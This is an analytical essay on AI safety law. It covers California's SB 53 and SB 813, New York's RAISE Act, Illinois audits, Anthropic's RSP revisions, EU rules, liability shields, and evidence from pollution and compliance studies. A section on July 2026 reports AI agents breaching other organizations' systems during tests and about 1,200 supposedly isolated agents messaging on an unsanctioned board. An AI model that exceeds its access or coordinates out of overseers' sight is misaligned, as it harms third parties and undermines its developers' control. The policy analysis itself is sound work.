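A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's source. AI companies influenced the law less directly, mainly by having already written the kind of safety framework it requires. The legislature's findings describe these frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" and cite inconsistent reporting by some developers as one reason for the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls SB 53 an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

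All three state laws also require companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Developers write some of those practices together, for example through the Frontier Model Forum. If most developers adopt a weak test, it can become the practice each cites in its framework.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, SB 315. According to Mondaq, the company called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" and said the three states were creating a de facto national framework. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to match the three states' laws.

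The timing shows that OpenAI was following the bill closely, but not that it shaped the text. OpenAI plausibly endorsed the bill because it preferred one familiar template to a different law in every state. It may also have done so because the template would require it to change little, though the annual audit is a real addition. Companies sometimes support regulation because it burdens smaller rivals more, but that motive is less plausible here because the framework and audit duties apply only to large developers.

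People also move between these institutions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists its contributors' later jobs. Michael Chen, one of its writers, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before they moved.

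None of this is evidence that anyone softened a recommendation to please a future employer. Few people understand both frontier AI and public policy, so some movement between jobs is unavoidable, and California probably benefits from hiring someone who knows the law this well. But the people who advise on the rules, receive the reports and work for the companies come from a small group, and an outsider can reasonably ask whether a proposal that the whole group dislikes would be considered seriously.

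### A promise that the company can change

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example of how these plans change. In version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

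Anthropic justifies its new policy by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved stronger ones, such as security against theft by governments, to the recommendations.

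The old pledge was weaker than it sounded. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily take the old policy as an unconditional promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied on LessWrong that the policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, which made the change "massive".

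Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest description of its limits is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also see value in two additions, under which Anthropic will publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. They worry mainly that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

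They also argue that the industry shouldn't settle too early on one kind of framework. Anthropic revises its own policy often. In April, it gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. By July 8, the policy had reached version 3.4, less than five months after version 3.0. No standards body could have kept up with these changes, but the freedom to revise its own policy also let Anthropic remove its most demanding promise.

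Suppose a company subject to all four regimes drops a similar pledge in 2028 from the framework it uses to comply with the law:

| Law | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus anything the state office has added by rule |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, and the next audit would check whether it did so |
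| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Show that it still reduces serious risks adequately, if the AI Office asks |

No state official would have to approve the change, and the state laws don't explain what makes a justification good enough. A developer could probably justify the change by saying that its competitors have made no such promise.

The 30-day period may also let the company abandon a promise before telling the public. On June 1, the company might find that its new model has crossed the threshold at which it promised to pause. If it releases the model anyway, it breaks its framework and risks a penalty. If it amends the framework on June 2, releases the model on June 3 and publishes its justification on July 2, it may have complied, because SB 53 doesn't say that a change takes effect only once the company publishes it. The Attorney General could argue that leaving the old promise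 online for a month was misleading, but a court would have to decide.

For Anthropic, SB 53 may not have required even a justification. A footnote in version 3.0 explains that Anthropic deals with the legal definitions in laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance frameworks, and the company has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It could therefore argue that the pause pledge was never part of the document that SB 53 enforces. SB 53's definition of a framework is broad, so the Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy counts too. (Anthropic explained the change publicly in any case.)

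A company with two documents can put its ambitious goals in the voluntary one and its modest duties in the legal one. SB 53 encourages this, because a company can be fined $1 million for breaking an ambitious promise but faces no penalty for making a modest one. This probably isn't why Anthropic dropped its pledge, though. Karnofsky writes that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he started months before Newsom signed SB 53.

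### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, the public learned that AI agents from two developers had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers an attack between July 11 and 13 on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

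SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is narrow:

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does it fit the July incidents? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed | No, the agents entered other organizations' systems |
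| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Apparently not, since the damage would have to be on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last row is the closest. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. A lawyer could call this deception that undermined the company's controls. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents hid nothing from the company, or that the episode happened within a test of hacking ability. The second reply is weaker, because a test of hacking does not necessarily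 test whether agents will deceive their developer.

If the Hugging Face attack qualified, OpenAI had until August 4 to report it. Under New York's 72-hour rule, the deadline would have been about July 23. But New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't help with an incident that falls outside it.

The duty to follow one's own framework might have applied even if the duty to report didn't. A framework must cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. Here too, a vague promise is safer for the company than a specific one. If a company had promised that agents under test could never reach the public internet, a breach would be good evidence that it broke its promise, but if it had promised only "appropriate isolation", its lawyers could argue that the isolation was appropriate and simply failed.

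The document that Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53 is separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, and the two can cover different risks. Version 3.0 of the policy removed its references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as an ability under assessment. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, so the compliance document has to address them even if the policy doesn't.

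Outsiders can't tell whether either company filed a report in California. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary, which will be anonymous and aggregated, until 2027. There are good reasons to keep details of a security failure confidential, but the public can't check whether the reporting system worked in its first serious test.

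A lawsuit by the Attorney General would be easier to see. The summary of Carnegie's report, published in November 2026, mentions models that gained unauthorized access to external databases but no enforcement under SB 53, which is only weak evidence that there had been none. The known investigations are federal. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. On September 30, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. But Axios reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the breach can't have prompted it.

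The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, three days after Anthropic's disclosure. From then on, it could have demanded documents about the tests, whether or not the breaches met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

### Who has the expertise to judge

Carnegie's report defends this kind of law as a response to a dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious risks. Frontier developers have much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose the evidence. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

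Basing laws on developers' own safety frameworks is a good answer to the worry about premature standardization. Under SB 53, a company that can no longer rely on reading its models' reasoning can switch to another safeguard without waiting for the legislature.

The "verify" half of the argument is weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power under SB 53 to test a model or inspect a company. In the Hugging Face case, the victim made the first public disclosure. Carnegie's report itself concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure it gets enough information about serious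 incidents.

SB 53 makes whistleblowing safer. Companies may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. These protections can help employees expose broken promises, but employees of a company that promised very little may have nothing to report.

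Martino Lena makes a deeper objection, which would apply even if officials could check everything. Some decisions that look technical are judgments about which risks to accept, and companies make these judgments for themselves. In one of her examples, GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task during testing, and OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is the cautious choice, because it risks overstating the model's abilities rather than missing them. But another company could count refusals as failures, and a reader who compared the two companies' scores might not notice the difference.

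Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra despite the decline in monitorability and to rely on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests might have measured the decline more precisely, but they couldn't have settled how much decline was acceptable.

Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to make all these decisions. She proposes a public list, owned by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make such a judgment. Each company would have to record its choice and its reasons at every point. The AI Office could then compare companies and challenge the outliers. This would keep the flexibility that Carnegie's report values, though a company could still fill in the list with stock phrases.

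Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them propose safeguards, but it doesn't by itself justify letting them decide how much risk the public has to accept. The state laws leave both to the company. The EU also lets the company propose safeguards, but gives a public body, the AI Office, the power to disagree. The Office has had that power only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how it will use it.

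### What the Illinois auditors will check

From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

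The auditor has to report on:

- whether the company substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to prevent them
- the company's internal controls, including whether it gave senior staff real authority over safety
- how the auditor did the work and what information it covered.

The section on frameworks also covers the reports that accompany new models and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to tell the state about critical safety incidents is in the next section of the act, so an auditor could approve a company that had failed to report one, unless the company's framework also promised to report such incidents.

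Under the act, the auditor checks whether the company met its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor is not required to assess whether that framework is strict enough, so Mondaq overstates the requirement when it describes these audits as examining "model risks and mitigations".

Two hypothetical companies show the difference. Company C's framework says a safety committee will meet once a year, decide whether any model has become dangerous and take whatever measures it considers appropriate. The committee meets, finds no danger and keeps good minutes. Company D promises to have an outside laboratory test its model every week during training, but misses three weeks out of 50.

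Company C would probably pass. The auditor might object that its framework doesn't adequately describe how the company defines and tests dangerous abilities, as the act requires, but the company could fix that by adding a second page of description. Company D probably runs the safer program, yet its auditor may have to report three deviations, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million from the company for failing to follow its framework. Its lawyers would have good reason to advise it to promise less next year.

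The audits could still catch a company that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it, which California has no routine way to detect. Each company must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so a reader could compare the reports on Company C and Company D and see how little Company C had promised.

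## Compliance as a defense against liability

If one of Company C's models injures someone, its lawyers will tell the court that an independent auditor approved the company every year. How much this helps depends on the weight the law gives to compliance:

| Effect of compliance | What happens in court |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The jury hears that the company followed the standard and weighs this with everything else |
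| Presumption | The court assumes that the company was careful unless the victim shows otherwise |
| Affirmative defense | The company wins if it proves that it complied, even if it was careless |
| Bar on the claim | The court dismisses the case, usually before trial |

A presumption of care can add little protection for a company, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the company was careless. The presumption matters only if it requires more than that, such as especially strong evidence.

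### Compliance is usually the minimum

American courts usually treat a safety statute as a minimum. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, a company that obeyed a statute can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. For example, a driver who stays under the speed limit in thick fog may still be negligent for driving too fast.

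Courts give industry standards similar weight. Fryc expects courts to treat harm from AI mostly as product defect cases, in which a developer can be liable even if it was careful. Most states let companies cite industry standards in such cases, but some do not.

The main exception is federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state law, including the right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was treating his artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale, through a type of review that took an average of 1,200 hours. The federal statute on medical devices prohibits states from adding safety requirements. The Supreme Court barred the patient's claims because they would have added such requirements, but it left room for suits over violations of the federal requirements.

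A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a suit over a drug whose label the FDA had approved. A musician had lost her forearm after a clinic injected the drug in a risky way, and she argued that the label should have warned more strongly against doing so. The drug statute had no clause like the one for devices, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

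Official approval therefore doesn't always protect a company. It did in the catheter case, but officials there had examined that particular product at length. None of the three state laws on frontier AI provides for a comparable review of a model.

### What happened to SB 813's legal shield

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of his California bill, SB 813, with a plan for private organizations to certify AI systems. That version would have protected AI companies without any official examining their models. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the legislature amended the bill eight times before Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026.

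The full texts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), show how the protection shrank:

| Version | What private organizations would do | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certify models and applications | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Certify models and applications | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Certify models and applications | No special effect |
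| July 2026 | Audit systems against standards from a new state commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 (signed) | Assess risks, if the state designates them as experts | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 version described the protection as "near total immunity". Under its reading, the defense covered companies that used a certified system as well as the developer. In one of its examples, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, and the family can't recover damages from the company or the developer.

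The May 2025 presumption was much weaker. A victim could overcome it with admissible evidence to the contrary, which anyone suing for negligence has to introduce anyway.

Both the defense and the presumption were removed before the law was signed. Under section 8898.4 of the signed law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts would probably have applied a similar rule without the law. The section also provides that failing to follow a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable.

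The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the law doesn't define these "identified standards" and that the clause could lead courts to expect audits that are meant to be voluntary. The first objection is fair. Earlier versions had a commission write the standards, but the signed law only has a state agency identify existing ones and doesn't explain how a standard qualifies.

### How California will choose its verifiers

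The signed law doesn't provide for the state to certify AI models. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. A designated organization may charge the companies it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. It must also report on its methods every year. The agency must set up a procedure for suspending organizations for reasons such as conflicts of interest or false statements.

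The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, so no company has to hire one of these organizations. The agency must state on its website that publishing the criteria doesn't amount to endorsing any AI system. That warning is useful because a company could easily advertise an assessment by a state-designated organization as if California had approved its model.

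The signed law dropped two good features of the 2025 bill along with its liability shield. Each designation would have expired after three years, and the Attorney General could have revoked one if new technology made the organization's methods obsolete. The signed law requires the agency to review its criteria "regularly" but sets no deadline. Losing these features matters less than it would have with the shield, because a bad assessment does not protect anyone from a lawsuit.

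### Texas, Colorado and the European Union

Section 552.105(e) of Texas's AI law gives a company a defense if it discovers its violation through an internal review and complies with the NIST framework or a similar one. Fryc describes the defense more broadly, as one for companies that comply with such a framework. A company can also escape liability if it discovers the violation through user feedback or adversarial testing, with no framework required. The law bans certain uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. The defense therefore doesn't help a company when an injured person sues for damages.

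Colorado's AI Act, as first passed, offered a similar defense but also required the company to fix the violation. That defense too applied only to cases brought by the Attorney General, and the act expressly left other legal claims unaffected. The working group's proposal to drop outside standards from the act would also remove a central part of the defense.

Fryc groups bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont with the Texas law, but they would go much further by protecting companies from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system according to industry best practices and send the Attorney General a data sheet covering foreseeable risks and the results of adversarial testing. A company that only uses the system would need only a risk management framework based on outside standards.

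The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more favorable to victims than the previous one. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

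Under Article 10, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Compliance does not create the opposite presumption. Article 11 excuses a company if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. That could protect a developer if a law forced it to use a harmful training method. It probably wouldn't protect a company that chose to follow a harmonized standard, even one that gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the company could have complied another way.

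Article 11 also excuses defects that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defense. The defense should help honest developers more than a checklist would, because it depends on what anyone could have known rather than on what the company wrote down.

### A better method that costs $10 million

Suppose a law requires an older safety method, and a developer learns of a better one. The better method would cost the developer an extra $10 million and reduce the expected damages from its product by $30 million.

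With full liability, the company adopts the newer method because spending $10 million to avoid paying $30 million leaves it $20 million ahead. If using the older method shields it completely from liability, the company would pay the $10 million for the newer one while other people received the whole benefit. It therefore keeps the older method, and the public suffers $30 million in preventable harm.

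A rebuttable presumption falls between these two cases. Some victims with good claims will lose or decide not to sue, but others will still win. If q is the share of the damages that victims recover, then:

company's gain from the better method = q × $30 million − $10 million

| Share of damages recovered | Company's gain | Does it adopt the better method? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (full liability) | $20 million | Yes |
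| 80% | $14 million | Yes |
| 50% | $5 million | Yes |
| 20% | −$4 million | No |
| 0% (complete shield) | −$10 million | No |

The company adopts the better method as long as victims recover more than a third of the damages. Even a mild presumption can push recovery below that level, because victims rarely recover everything under ordinary law. Some never learn that an AI system caused their loss, and others can't afford a lawyer. If they would recover 60 percent without the presumption, and the presumption cuts this in half to 30 percent, the better method would save the company only $9 million in damages, so it would keep the older one.

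Even full liability has limits, because a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up with $8 million might decline to spend $10 million on safety however large the expected damages are. It would need a direct legal duty to use the better method, or insurance with premiums that reflected the risk.

### Why offer protection at all

The main argument for liability protection is that it gives companies a reason to let outsiders examine their systems. An auditor's report can become evidence against the company, which is one reason New York City employers may have kept unfavorable bias audits private. If certification brings some legal benefit, more companies will accept that risk. The findings in the 2025 versions of SB 813 also argued that lower litigation risk would encourage investment and that certification would give careful companies a market advantage.

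Protection from liability can also give developers certainty. A developer chooses its safeguards before a release, but a jury judges them after someone has been hurt, when the danger looks more obvious than it did. A company that has followed a published standard can reasonably want to know that this will count in its defense. But a presumption may not provide much certainty. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that the one in SB 813 could lead to more complex court cases.

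Defenders add that the state can withdraw the protection. Under the March 2025 bill, the Attorney General could have revoked an organization's designation after a model it certified caused significant harm. But the defense depended on whether the system was certified when the injury happened, so revocation would not have helped people who had already been injured. Repealing a liability protection can take decades. Michigan protected the makers of FDA-approved drugs from most injury suits from 1996 until a repeal took effect in 2024.

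### Who gains from a weak standard

The Judiciary Committee's analysis argued that a liability shield limits safety to what certification requires, because certified developers would have little financial reason to do more. It warned of a "check-the-box" approach. It pointed out that companies using a certified system would have an incentive not to look for dangers, since knowing about them could make any resulting harm look intentional.

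A shield also gives the companies it covers more reason to influence what the standard requires. In the $10 million example, a company with full liability adopts the better method anyway, so it loses nothing if the standard is updated to require it. A company with a complete shield would have to spend $10 million to keep its protection after the update. It could rationally spend almost that much on lobbying to prevent the change, and five similar companies could together spend nearly $50 million. Just Security points out that industry members of standards groups already have reasons to keep specifications loose.

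The certifiers have interests too. The committee worried that they would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as certifiers. This doesn't show that Fathom wanted weak standards, and a group of academics and civil society experts also supported the bill. But the state would have needed an independent way to check the certifiers' work, and the March 2025 version of the bill had them audit their own independence.

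The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that a shield was unnecessary because a company can already tell a court that it followed a good standard. These lawyers would lose business if the shield passed, but their argument is sound. When compliance counts only as evidence, following a strong standard helps a company a great deal and following a weak one helps very little, whereas a complete shield protects the company equally in both cases.

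### Can a shield keep the incentive to improve?

An expiry date on a compliance certificate limits how long a company can rely on an outdated method to avoid liability. Suppose a better method costs $10 million to adopt and would prevent $10 million of harm a year for three years. If the certificate protects the company from liability for all three years, the company has no financial reason to adopt the method during that time. If the certificate lasts one year and can't be renewed without the better method, the company can put off adopting it for a year. It then adopts the method, because damages for the remaining two years would cost it $20 million, but the delay still causes $10 million of harm.

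This works only if the certifier updates its requirements before renewing a certificate. The three-year limit in the 2025 bill applied to the certifier, which could set the length of each certificate in its own plan. Even a three-year certificate would have lasted twice as long as SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI dropped after 18 months.

Another option is to exclude risks the developer knew about from the protection. The company in the committee's example would then be liable for the pedestrian's death because it had noticed the problems with its cars. But this can reward developers for not looking for risks. Suppose a developer would have to spend $1 million on a study to discover a danger, and another $10 million to fix it. It can keep its protection without spending anything by skipping the study, but if it does the study, it has to pay for the fix as well or lose the protection.

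A legislature could extend the exclusion to risks that the company should have known about. That would deal with deliberate ignorance, but a court would then have to decide what a careful developer would have discovered. This is nearly the same question as in an ordinary negligence case, so the shield would no longer provide much certainty. Protecting only companies that study the risks is more promising. The Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills do something like this by requiring developers to test their systems and report the risks they find, though a company could still choose easy tests.

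Texas's general product liability law is a useful model. A manufacturer that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk is presumed not liable. The victim can rebut that presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government or misrepresented it. A similar rule for AI would let courts examine the standard, so an obsolete one would protect companies less. Companies would also gain less from lobbying for a weak standard.

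A more modest design would protect certified companies only from punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. If the $30 million in the example is all compensation, the company still adopts the better method and gains nothing by lobbying against an update. The law could exclude known dangers here too, as courts did in some of the cases Fryc cites. But the reward may be too small, because a company that doesn't expect to face punitive damages would have no legal reason to seek certification.

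## What separates substantive from cosmetic compliance across the cases

Leaving out the hypothetical laws, six real sets of rules remain to compare.

| Rules | What they require | Who writes the requirement | Who checks | What they measure | How it changes | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's annotation and service standards | Trained annotators, human approval of safety items, tests of the model | Officials, with AI companies among the drafters | The company, then the internet regulator | Records, and the share of acceptable answers | New questions monthly, new text in 14 months | Tight political control, and agencies that coach for the test |
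| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit and notices to applicants | City Council and a city agency | An auditor the employer hires | Impact ratios | New law or agency rules | 18 of 391 employers had posted audits |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Risk management, good data, logs, human oversight | EU legislators, then standards bodies | National authorities, some not yet appointed | Largely the company's own criteria | New editions of standards | One standard in effect, duties postponed |
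| State laws on frontier AI | A published safety plan that the company follows | Legislators, then each developer | State officials, plus an auditor in Illinois from 2028 | Whether the company kept to its plan | The company revises its plan | No publicly known enforcement |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Assessing and reducing serious risks | EU legislators, with a voluntary code | The AI Office | The company's criteria, which it must justify | The Commission can move the threshold | Enforceable only since August 2026 |
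| California's SB 813 | Nothing, since assessments are voluntary | Legislators, then each verifier | Verifiers the state designates | Whatever the verifier's method covers | "Regular" review of criteria | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The most common failure is that companies set part of the standard they are judged by. New York employers set the weights that decide whether the law covers their software. Chinese developers write their own test questions, and American developers write the plan they have to follow. Checking documents instead of behavior is nearly as common. The Chinese inspection of annotation does this, and the Illinois audits probably will too.

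Other failures were each specific to one case. Only the EU made companies wait for standards that didn't exist, and only New York City let an employer escape an audit by changing a formula by a few percentage points. China's list of risks leaves out cyberattacks and weapons mainly because its drafters cared more about other things, and no auditor could have fixed that.

The table can't show what would have worked better, because no government has tried two versions of one of these laws on similar companies. Researchers have done something close to that in pollution control.

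### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state pollution board. The board recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the readings.

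Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test another arrangement. Over two years, they studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants paid.
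- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors weren't expecting it. At those plants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often by a small margin that was unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from picking better auditors.

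About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured the plants' emissions separately. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

A 20 percent check sounds modest, but an auditor who lies habitually is unlikely to escape it. If an auditor falsifies n readings and each has an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat, then:

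chance that at least one false reading gets a repeat = 1 − 0.8^n

The chance of catching at least one false reading is 67 percent if there are five and 89 percent if there are ten. The check can miss some false readings and still work, as long as auditors who lie repeatedly can expect to lose future work.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The higher fee alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat readings, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if assignment weren't random.

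The new system didn't solve the problem of missing audits. In both groups, around 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a given year, and plants that don't file usually claim to be exempt. New York City's employers also skip audits by claiming exemption, and better auditors can't help if no one hires them. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to other sectors. Sulfur dioxide can be measured against a legal limit, but two honest auditors may well disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous.

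### What required plans achieved in factories

The state laws on frontier AI require a plan instead of setting a numerical limit. The nearest test of that approach comes from American laws that made factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied 14 states that adopted such laws, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under a planning law were more likely than other plants to reduce pollution at its source, and they cut their toxic releases by more. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that Bennear estimated the extra reduction in releases at nearly 60,000 pounds.

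This supports the idea that requiring companies to plan can change what they do. Companies don't search for every saving that would also help the environment, because searching takes time and money. If the law makes them search, they will probably act on whatever pays for itself.

The figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register that relies on the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. According to a related paper, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, releases changed in response to filing fees and non-reporting penalties only for chemicals that regulators can easily monitor. A model's ability to deceive its developer is harder to monitor than any of those chemicals.

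Coglianese and Nash discuss three other studies, with weaker or more complicated results:

| Program | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers required suppliers to adopt environmental management systems | Survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, using their own accounts | Better on energy use, recycling and spills, no significant difference elsewhere |
| A voluntary federal program for metal finishers | Performance of about 300 firms compared with 1992 | Many improvements came before the program began in 1998 |
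| A federal effort to clean up the Charles River in Boston | Case study of water quality and enforcement | Large improvement, with enforcement playing a major role |

The metal finishers are a warning for anyone evaluating an AI law. A company that already tests its models carefully will comply easily, and researchers who survey it afterwards may credit the law with work the company was doing anyway. The evidence on the planning laws is less open to this problem because Bennear could compare plants in different states.

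These figures don't measure how long the gains lasted. The gains may shrink over time, since a plant can fix a wasteful process only once. But some participants at the conference where the studies were presented expected the largest benefits to come later, when a company next redesigned a product or production line. Many also doubted that planning alone would get companies to make large investments. Coglianese and Nash conclude that planning requirements deserve more use but are too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection.

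### How paperwork comes to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how companies' compliance measures can end up defining what the law requires. She studied American employment discrimination law, which banned discrimination without specifying how employers had to prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. As more employers adopted these measures, they came to look like the normal way to comply. Employers' lawyers then cited them in court, and judges began to accept their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

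Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the meaning of the law comes partly from inside the organizations it regulates. She and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. The opinions are good evidence of how judges reason, but the researchers couldn't tell from them how many of the employers had discriminated.

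AI law may be at an early stage of the same process if courts come to rely on vendors' internal documents, as Just Security predicts. How much weight courts give an SB 813 audit in a lawsuit will depend on whether judges ask what the auditor tested.

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, was more concerned with incentives. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she argued that American law in many fields reduces the liability of companies with internal compliance programs, although there is little evidence that the programs prevent misconduct. An effective program could in some cases cut a company's criminal fine by as much as 95 percent. If courts and prosecutors can't easily tell an effective program from a cosmetic one, companies have good reason to buy the cheaper one, and the lawyers and consultants who sell programs have little reason to object.

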